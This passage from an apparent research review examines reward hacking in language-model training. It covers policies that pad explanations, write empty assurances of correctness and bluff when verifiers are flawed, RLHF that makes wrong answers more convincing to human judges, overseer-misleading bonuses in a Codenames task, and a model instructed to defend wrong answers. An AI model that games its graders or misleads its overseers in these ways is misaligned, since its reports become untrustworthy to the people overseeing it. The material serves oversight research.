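These gaps in accuracy are large. Smaller differences can mislead because an error rate doesn't show which answers the grader gets wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this with one of their deliberately faulty arithmetic checkers, which accepted any number close enough to the right one. Policies trained with it improved and then levelled off. The researchers then changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the remaining errors all pushed the policy in the same direction.

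Random errors are harder to exploit because no feature of an answer reliably triggers them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simulated monitors with random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

### A task with an exact true score

Huang's oracle was a language model, which could make mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true score of every answer. In this task, a list of access rules decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features combine into 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to check them all.

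The policy sees a situation, the rules and the decision, and explains in two to four sentences why the rules led to that decision. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the decision would stay the same however the other features changed. It is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. The true score rewards explanations that cite a minimal reason and little else:

true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

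Precision here is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites. The program also deducts points if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision.

The team built seven kinds of imperfect verifier. One of them, the sufficiency proxy, checks only how far the cited features settle the decision, so irrelevant features never lower its score. In one case late in training, the policy cited eight features to explain a decision when only three mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, so the true score was 0.55, but the proxy gave a perfect 1.

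### Auditing the verifier before training

Before training any policy, the team measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores. A tie counts as half an error. A perfect ranking has a selection error of 0, and random choice has 0.5.

The sign of the gap shows whether the verifier scores too high or too low on average:

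gap = average of (verifier's score − true score)

A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

The audit set contained six kinds of explanation for each of 60 situations. An explanation could cite a complete minimal reason, half of one, every feature, only irrelevant features, or no features, or it could give the wrong decision. The table shows three of these kinds for a made-up situation whose only minimal reason has four features.

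| Explanation | Precision | Recall | True score | Sufficiency proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the 4 features that matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites 2 of them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Below 1 |
| Cites all 10 features | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |

The proxy can't distinguish the padded explanation from the best one, and it scores the padded one above a short explanation with a higher true score. An audit set without padded explanations would have missed this weakness. On a set that included them, the proxy had a selection error of 0.208 and a positive gap, so the team could see before training that the proxy would reward padding.

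The policy then learned to pad its explanations. After 150 steps of training on the proxy, the proxy's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The padded explanations cited more features but used fewer words than before, so a developer watching for longer answers would have missed the padding.

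Padding is closer to persuasion than Huang's meaningless answers were, since an explanation that lists every possible concern can look thorough. But the sufficiency proxy is a hand-written program, not a grader trained on easy labels. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a policy trains against a flawed grader, but it doesn't test whether training on easy data produces one.

### Ranking, optimism and the size of the damage

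The audit also corrected the team's expectation that a Claude Haiku judge would be exploited. They expected this because, early in training, the judge scored explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. But it ranked the audit explanations well, with a selection error of 0.090, and its average gap on them was slightly negative. The policy trained with it reached a true score of 0.865, about as good as training on the true score itself. As with best-of-n, adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect this kind of training.

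Random errors did more harm here than the results for monitors would suggest. One verifier misread whether an explanation cited each feature 15% of the time. With ten features, this affected about 80% of explanations:

1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80

With the noisy verifier, the true score ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, about as low as with the sufficiency proxy. The noisy verifier's score was also low, at 0.515 and 0.346, so a developer would have known that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency proxy's near-perfect score would have hidden the problem.

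Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the damage, meaning how far the final true score fell short of the score after exact training:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

A step gives no learning signal if every answer in the group gets the same score. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic verifier did more than twice as much damage for the same selection error and learning signal. For one run with the sufficiency proxy, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. The formula was fitted to data that included this run, so the match doesn't show that it can predict new ones.

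A second implementation reproduced the direction of the effect, but the effect was smaller. The sufficiency proxy did some damage in all ten new runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. In three of those runs, the damage was within two standard errors of zero. The team tested several possible explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and the only training task was explaining access decisions.

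They also tested the models on real access rules that none of the models had seen. The model that had learned to pad scored highest on average, because citing nearly everything happened to score well, but the differences between models were within the margin of error. An exact score reflects only what its formula measures, and the formula can reward the wrong behavior.

### A collapse that came late in training

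The verifiers in Huang's study had an answer key. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy without one, on the grade-school problems from Cobbe's team. After each solution, they asked a language model whether the answer was correct and used the model's log probability of "Yes" as the reward. In the main experiment, the same model wrote and evaluated the answers.

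At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or assuring the reader that it must be correct. These solutions are closer to the persuasive answers in the argument, because they give reasons, though empty ones, to accept a wrong result. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse.

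The researchers then gave the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and fell only slightly when it was 1%. The policy did not have access to these answers, so it had no direct way to detect when an empty assurance would fail.

The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If an assurance raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer from 0.80 to 0.90, the reward rises by log(0.90/0.80) ≈ 0.12. When the evaluator can see the correct answer, the probability might be 0.999 for a correct solution and 0.001 for a wrong one, a difference in reward of about 6.9. One problem with a known answer could then influence training almost 60 times as much as one without.

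Egashira and colleagues needed far more help from a correct checker. Using the correct checker every tenth step largely fixed the runs that had levelled off. But when their faulty checker rewarded a habit that usually went with wrong answers, they had to use the correct one every second step to prevent collapse. Their rewards were 0 or 1, and the training method rescaled them within each group, so steps with the correct checker carried no extra weight.

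The remedy may also be harder to apply to problems that nobody can check. Rentschler and Roberts spread the correct answers across problems of the same kind. If developers had answers only for easy problems, the policy might learn to solve those honestly and still write empty assurances for the hard ones.

### What the training record cannot show

In all these runs, the researchers could detect the failure because they had information that the policy's reward didn't include. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that some such information is necessary. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then:

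share of answers that are correct = p(1 − q)

If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%. The developers see only the rise in p. In general, correctness falls whenever the loss from the growth of q exceeds the gain from the growth of p:

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The proof that the training record can't reveal whether accepted answers are wrong compares a case where all of them are correct with one where some are not. The verifier gives the same scores in both cases, so training produces the same answers, scores and weights, and no monitor that uses only this record can tell the cases apart. A person who reads the answers can, but only by using knowledge of what is correct. Spotting the errors would have been easy with Huang's meaningless answers and would be difficult with a subtly wrong proof.

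Moya and colleagues also found that accepted errors can reinforce themselves, because the more often they occur, the more they influence the next update. In a small simulation, correctness improved when 10% of the answers accepted at the start were wrong. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They then tested a remedy on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and trained the model away from the errors they found, correctness rose to 95.2%. The test favored the remedy, because the audits gave perfect labels and every prompt contained a hint that made the same kind of error easy to find.

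### What an audit set needs to contain

An audit set needs the kinds of wrong answers that training could make common. The most useful examples are pairs of answers to the same problem that differ in one respect, such as padding or a confident assurance, because training depends on which answer the grader ranks higher. A solution and a reworded version with the same mathematics also make a useful pair. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy trained on a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its answers.

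The set also needs answers that seem too absurd to include. If only one of 2,000 answers is meaningless, accepting it lowers accuracy by just 0.05 percentage points, so each kind of bad answer needs its own error rate and enough examples to measure it. Even if a grader rejects all 100 meaningless answers in a set, its true acceptance rate for them could be about 3%, since a grader with that rate would reject all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A model trained against that grader might learn to produce the meaningless answers it accepts.

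People can't anticipate every trick a policy might use. Arunkumar's team could guess that a policy would pad its explanations because there were only ten features to cite, but a long proof can go wrong in many more ways. Automated attacks help, but Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model that withstood them and still failed in training.

The audit set should therefore include answers from a policy that has trained on the grader for a while. *No Free Checker* recommends measuring a grader's errors on answers from both the first and last versions of the policy. It also puts a number on its check by an independent panel of graders:

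share of the gain that transfers = rise in the panel's score / rise in the grader's score

If the grader's score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the panel's from 0.55 to 0.61, only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's score. This comparison doesn't require known correct answers, but a panel can share a weakness, as Rentschler and Roberts's four evaluators did. A set of hard problems with hidden correct answers is safer. It should include problems that the policy can't yet solve.

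## Whether training on approval taught models to mislead people

The graders that policies exploited in those runs were programs and language models, and a person would have noticed some of the tricks at once. But people also act as graders in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and a policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a policy's wrong answers more convincing to people. Human judges accepted more wrong answers from the policy after this training. A later attempt to repeat part of the experiment found that the policy rarely had enough information to answer correctly.

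### Two tasks and a time limit

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen's team kept two choices for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, had to pick one and argue for it. For the programming task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote programs for APPS problems. As in the experiment by Sun's team, a program had to pass every test, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

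Having people rate every training answer would have cost too much, so the team used cheaper substitutes. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments from this task, and a more general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as closely as one person's judgements correlated with another's (0.63).

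People then judged the answers that models gave to 250 questions per task before and after training, without knowing which model had written each answer. For reading, 35 judges had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
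|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers judged correct | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. Wen and colleagues report that false acceptance rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increases were 59% and 62%.

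The team calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained policy failing on different questions. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise either. When the team trained policies directly on correctness, the policies became more accurate and the false acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

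### What the convincing answers looked like

Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong choices often undermined themselves. In one case, it defended choice A at length and then concluded in favor of B. After training, the arguments stuck to one choice and cited evidence that seemed relevant, even when the policy had made it up. One judge accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its invented statistics.

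The wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of a judge's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely on tests. In one example, the judge recognized that the original policy's program was wrong but accepted the trained policy's program, even though it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the original.

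Wen's team also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activations. Earlier researchers had done this with a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears, and their probe ranked a flawed program above a sound one 99.3% of the time. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy, and Wen's team got no better results when they used a small neural network instead and tried many settings.

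They concluded that a method's success on deliberately deceptive models is poor evidence that it will detect unintended deception. A simpler explanation may be that the sleeper agent has to represent whether it is sabotaging a program, while an RLHF policy may not represent that its program is wrong, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They reproduced the pattern in training, where reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

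One possible reason is that the code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The reward models were given none of the story, only the question, the choices and the policy's answer with its argument. On most questions, the policy could only guess, and the reward model couldn't check the guess, so it had little to reward except a more plausible argument.

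Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required a newer policy, Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. (In their appendix, they describe the training curve as rising from 36% to 70%.) The reward also rose, so higher scores now accompanied more accurate answers.

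To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new policy and instructions but again shortened the stories for the policy and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. The missing information therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the older model or its instructions must have contributed. The researchers didn't test these two separately, and they overstate the case in their summary by attributing the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

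The test may also have missed some persuasion. It counted reward hacking only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. A policy guessing between two choices has little accuracy to lose, so its arguments could become more convincing while its accuracy stayed at 50%. Only human judges could have settled this, and the replication had none. The replication also covered just one of the three setups, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors.

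The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a policy without these limits, so nobody knows how much of the 18-point rise would remain.

### How much of the result survives

Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward models deliberately, because real judges also work with limited information. They argued that people short of time can't check a long text, and that common training software also shortens inputs. They had not told the policies to mislead anyone or explicitly rewarded them for doing so.

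The reply is more convincing about intent than about realism. Even with only three minutes, the judges in this study could look up a quotation in the passage, while a reward model without the passage can't check anything. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices, although an appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage.

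The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it does less damage to the argument about persuasive answers. A reward model that isn't given the story has to score answers by plausibility, so the experiment resembles the worked example of a policy trained against a plausibility-tracking grader. As the argument predicts, the wrong answers became more convincing to people whose verdicts had played no part in the training. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such a grader, but a reward model that can't check a hard proof may have to rely on plausibility in much the same way.

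The dispute also suggests that persuasion should be expected when a model cannot find the correct answer, or when a correct answer earns no extra reward. Both were true of most reading questions. In programming, the model could learn to write correct programs more often, as training on the full set of tests showed. But a program that passed the two simplest tests received the same reward whether or not it was correct.

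### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, turned a similar idea into a rule that predicts how training will end. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and answers either CORRECT or BUGGY, and if it answers BUGGY, it must give an input on which the function fails. One function should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression but uses n − 2 where it needs n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so this input proves that the function is buggy.

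A test can confirm that a program is wrong but can't prove that it is right. The reward therefore pays b for every CORRECT, without checking it. It pays r for BUGGY with a working counterexample and nothing for BUGGY with a failed one. On a buggy program, CORRECT is a bluff that always pays b. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p, so it earns pr on average. Honesty should survive if

pr / b > 1

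p is low when the model can rarely find correct answers, and r/b is low when correct answers are poorly rewarded. If a model finds the bug 77% of the time, r must be at least 1.3 times b. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, as it might on very hard problems, r must be more than 20 times b.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule mainly on logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model received a reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. To get the higher reward for "underivable", it had to list everything that does follow, which a program could check. As a control, they ran a lottery that rewarded "underivable" at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The lottery gave the same average reward at the start, but getting better at the task did not increase it.

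The table shows how often the model still gave the honest verdict on underivable puzzles at the end of training. Its initial success rate was 0.77.

| pr/b at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in every run | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. With the checker at 0.95, the model's success rate rose to about 0.87, which brought pr/b above 1 before bluffing replaced the attempts. Attempts under the lottery didn't improve this way, and every lottery run that started below the threshold collapsed into bluffing.

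The rule also did well in the other experiments, which included two programming models and grade-school problems where a model could answer "I don't know". No run that started above 1 ended in collapse. But in several of these tests the threshold is known only roughly, and many results come from a single run.

### Why a larger reward for honesty isn't enough

The simple rule leaves out the correct programs, on which CORRECT is the right answer. Learning to say CORRECT about them also makes the model likelier to say it about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this pull, so that a training step makes the model more honest only if

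p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong early in training and fades as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs. With pr/b at 1.25, one programming model's rate of honest verdicts on buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% and had recovered only to 39% after 100 steps.

Raising the reward for honest attempts avoids this dip, but raising it too far causes the opposite error. With pr/b at 3, the two programming models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. It worked better to start with a generous reward that required proof and reduce it once the model had improved. On harder puzzles, models trained this way ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained on the lower reward from the start.

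The collapsed models still represented the truth. A probe fitted before training could still tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, correctly ranking a random pair with one of each 92–99% of the time. Wen's probe failed on a policy that may have been unable to find the correct answers, whereas these models had been giving correct answers before they collapsed. The methods also differed, because Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their probe to the puzzles themselves.

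This experiment tests when a policy switches from honest attempts to bluffing, but not whether its wrong answers become more convincing. A bluff here always receives reward b, so the model gains nothing by improving it. With a learned grader, practice can increase the reward for bluffing. In the earlier worked example, the grader at first accepted half of all honest answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, so a bluff would have received less reward than an honest attempt. After training made wrong answers look right, they received as much reward as correct ones.

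### When correct answers are within reach

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that developers can't avoid persuasion just by choosing problems within a policy's ability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge saw each solution but not the reference answer, and could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

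The policy started slightly below the judge's level, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6%. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A policy trained on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so higher accuracy was still possible when the decline began. Solving more problems may have been the easiest way to raise the reward early in training, but exploiting the judge's mistakes may later have become easier than solving the remaining problems.

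In a second version, the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better with further training. The critic could also exploit the judge. When Kenton's team set no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured false acceptance directly on the grade-school problems from Cobbe's team. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against judges that didn't see the correct answers. For each pairing, Wang set the judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then kept the threshold fixed. The table shows six of the twelve pairings and two comparison runs that used correct labels as the reward. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the later false acceptance rates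 are averages over steps 101–150.

| Source of reward | Policy size | Accuracy at the start and after 150 steps | False acceptance rate at the start and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 3B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 7B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 56% → 98% |
| 3B judge | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 36% → 78% |
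| 7B judge | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |
| Correct labels | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
| Correct labels | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

On a larger set of 500 problems, training with correct labels raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while the 0.5B policy's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that in such short training the 1.5B policy could learn to solve more problems and the 0.5B policy largely could not, but both learned to get more wrong answers accepted.

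Some of these answers would not fool a careful person. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out all three numbers correctly, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted that answer. The judges were general-purpose models, not graders trained on easy problems, so the experiment doesn't test how a grader comes to make such mistakes.

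Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In Wang's runs, the policies exploited every judge, even though nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy. The damage depended more clearly on how well a judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones than on its advantage over the policy, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations.

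## Rewarding a model for misleading its overseer in a word game

The policies in Wang's runs learned to fool their judges without any extra reward for wrong answers. Rewarding a policy for misleading its judge shows how much worse its answers could get before the judge's score revealed the decline. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025), a LessWrong post about a project mentored by Julian Michael, describes such an experiment with a simplified version of the party game Codenames.

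### The game and its flawed overseers

The policy sees six good words and four bad words and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad word. The policy's true score is the number of good words guessed before that:

true score = number of good words closer to the clue than the closest bad word

The policy trains on an overseer's estimate of this score. Each overseer is a short Python function that can call the guessing program to find which of two words is closer to the clue. An overseer without flaws computes the true score. A lazy overseer skips two of the good words, and a negligent one skips two of the bad words. A biased overseer checks every word but halves the similarity of two bad ones.

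Suppose the clue is "ocean" and the words have these made-up similarities to it. The good words are wave (0.70), ship (0.62), whale (0.55), salt (0.41), map (0.30) and piano (0.08). The bad words are island (0.58), desert (0.35), clock (0.12) and judge (0.05).

| Overseer | Mistake | Score for "ocean" |
|---|---|---|
| No flaws | None | 2 |
| Lazy | Skips ship and piano | 1 |
| Negligent | Skips island and clock | 4 |
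| Biased | Counts island as 0.29 and clock as 0.06 | 4 |

The last two overseers give 4 to a clue worth 2. They are like a person reviewing a draft law who misses a legally significant clause, or who is too attached to certain provisions to judge them fairly.

### Three protocols

In the basic protocol, the overseer estimates the score as above. In the consultancy protocol, the policy also lists the good words it is aiming for, and the overseer only decides whether the program will guess all of them. The overseer no longer has to search the good words, so laziness does no harm.

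The critiques protocol adds a second model, trained alongside the policy, that argues against the clue. If the policy lists wave, ship and whale as targets, the critic can reply that the program will guess "island" before "whale". The overseer decides whether any of three such critiques is right. The overseer no longer has to search the bad words either, so negligence does no harm.

Neither addition corrects bias, because the overseer still has to compare words and gets some comparisons wrong. The biased overseer counts "island" as 0.29 and "whale" as 0.55, so it rejects a valid critique.

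The two added protocols produce a yes or no, which the researchers had to turn into a reward. When they gave one point per target for a list the overseer accepted, policies aimed for a single word. If each target has a 50% chance of being right, one target earns 0.5 points on average and three earn only 3 × 0.125 = 0.375. So the researchers made the reward grow exponentially with the number of targets. The overseers' scores are therefore on a different scale from those in the basic protocol, but the true scores remain comparable.

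### A bonus for the overseer's mistakes

Some policies also earned a bonus when the flawed overseer scored a clue higher than a flawless reference overseer did. A simple formula of this kind is:

reward = overseer's score + strength × (overseer's score − reference score)

With a bonus strength of 0.75, a clue that both overseers score at 4 earns 4. A clue that the flawed overseer scores at 4 and the reference at 2 earns 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.5. Training therefore favors the misleading clue, even though the flawed overseer scores both clues equally. The bonus is zero when the overseers agree. An earlier version lacked this property and made training worse even with a flawless overseer.

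The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B and tested each on 4,096 random games. The table compares policies trained without the bonus to policies trained with a bonus strength of 0.75.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No flaws | 3.29 → 3.29 | 100% → 100% |
| Basic | Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 49% → 66% |
| Basic | Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
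| Basic | Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

With the basic protocol and the negligent overseer, the bonus lowered the true score by 38% but the overseer's score by only 5%, from 4.22 to 4.00. A developer who saw only the overseer's score would have had little reason to worry. The effect was similar with a milder flaw, where the overseer skipped just one bad word. A bonus half as strong then lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's score by about 0.05.

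Some of the damage occurred without any bonus. Ordinary training against the negligent overseer gave a true score of 2.78, compared with 3.29 against a flawless one. With flaws that the protocol didn't cover, the true score tended to level off during ordinary training while the overseer's score kept rising. With the bonus, the true score rose and then fell.

The lazy overseer's accuracy went up because it underestimates clues. The formula penalizes clues that are better than the overseer rates them, so the policy's clues got worse until they were closer to the overseer's estimates. The developer gets somewhat worse clues but is misled less often. This fits the finding by Arunkumar's team that optimistic verifiers do more damage than pessimistic ones.

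### How much the critiques helped

The small drop under critiques, from 2.95 to 2.87, is weak evidence of how well critics would make up for careless people. The negligent overseer's flaw is in a search that the overseer never performs under this protocol, so the program behaves identically with and without the flaw. The researchers checked that the first few training steps matched exactly and then stopped the duplicate runs. The experiment does show that a policy and a critic could learn to play well this way, with the overseer judging 91% of games correctly.

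The game also makes false critiques easy to reject, because one comparison is enough to check each of them. Objections to a proof or a research plan can be wrong and still sound convincing. Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics critic that exploited its judge until they limited the length of its critiques.

With the biased overseer, the bonus lowered the true score by 1.23 under the basic protocol, but by only 0.38 under consultancy and 0.20 under critiques. Neither added protocol corrects bias, so the smaller drops may only mean that the policies had not yet learned to exploit it. Even with flawless overseers, policies learned more slowly under these protocols, taking about 200 steps under consultancy and about 300 under critiques to reach a true score of 2.7, compared with about 50 under the basic protocol. The researchers suspected that longer training might have produced larger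 drops.

Their best-of-n results support this. Instead of training a policy, they drew random clues, gave each its best targets and critiques, and kept the clue with the highest reward, including any bonus. With critiques and the biased overseer, the bonus now lowered the true score from 2.25 to 1.16. The drop was about the same under the basic protocol, from 2.24 to 1.16, so the critique protocol itself gave no protection against bias.

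One explanation the researchers offer for the stronger effect is that best-of-n can exploit noise in the guessing program's similarity scores. Best-of-n also calculates each clue's reward before choosing, whereas a trained policy has to write a misleading clue without seeing its reward.

The policies were small and the task was artificial. A one-word clue leaves no room for a convincing argument, and the researchers wrote the overseers' flaws by hand instead of training a grader on easy problems.

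### Telling a model to defend a wrong answer

Asking a capable model to deceive is much easier than training it to. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) did this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each question and told it to defend a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't know about the instruction, could challenge the argument for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting it.

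Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. In a second condition, Sonnet's instructions also said that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defense. Haiku then accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

In other runs, Sonnet answered the same questions without being told to deceive. It got 47 wrong at first, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (15%) unchanged. Haiku therefore accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate ones, probably because honest mistakes occur on questions that are hard for Sonnet, and probably for Haiku too, while the deceptive runs included every question. The low rates in the deceptive runs may be largely due to questions on which Haiku could easily recognize a wrong answer.

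On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the same pair did much worse even without any deception. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its correct ones. The likelihood ratio was about 0.8, so Haiku's acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence that an answer was wrong.

### Why 9% is not an upper limit

An instructed model makes a fresh attempt at each question. Unlike a trained policy, it never learns from the verdicts which arguments this verifier tends to accept.

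Suppose Haiku accepts 60% of the wrong answers that Sonnet defends with a certain kind of argument and 5% of the rest. If Sonnet uses this kind of argument 2% of the time, the overall acceptance rate is:

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.061

The rate in the first condition is 6.1%, but a policy that learned to use the argument every time would reach 60%. Testing more questions would make the 6.1% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 60%. Zhang and colleagues note that their rates cover two strategies, not every way a model might adapt.

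*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* shows how much training can add to prompting. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Over three turns, each model tried to raise another model's estimate of the probability of conviction, which started at 0.1 in the harder version. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the estimate by 0.49 and the 8-billion-parameter one by 0.37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 0.86, close to the largest possible increase of 0.90.

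The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the models were not explicitly rewarded for inventing them. The study still measures persuasion in general rather than the acceptance of wrong answers, because a prosecutor can also persuade by presenting real evidence better. The trained models also became worse at recognizing invented claims, so some of the falsehoods were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies. A closer comparison with the GPQA test would involve training the deceptive prover itself with reinforcement learning, as researchers have done with "sneaky" provers in mathematics.

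A real upper limit has to hold for every strategy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organizer who checks a schedule against a list of 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one, a requirement chosen at random exposes the problem with a probability of at least 1%, whatever the model that wrote the schedule argues. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the chance that a bad schedule passes n checks is at most:

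(1 − 0.90 × 0.01)^n = 0.991^n

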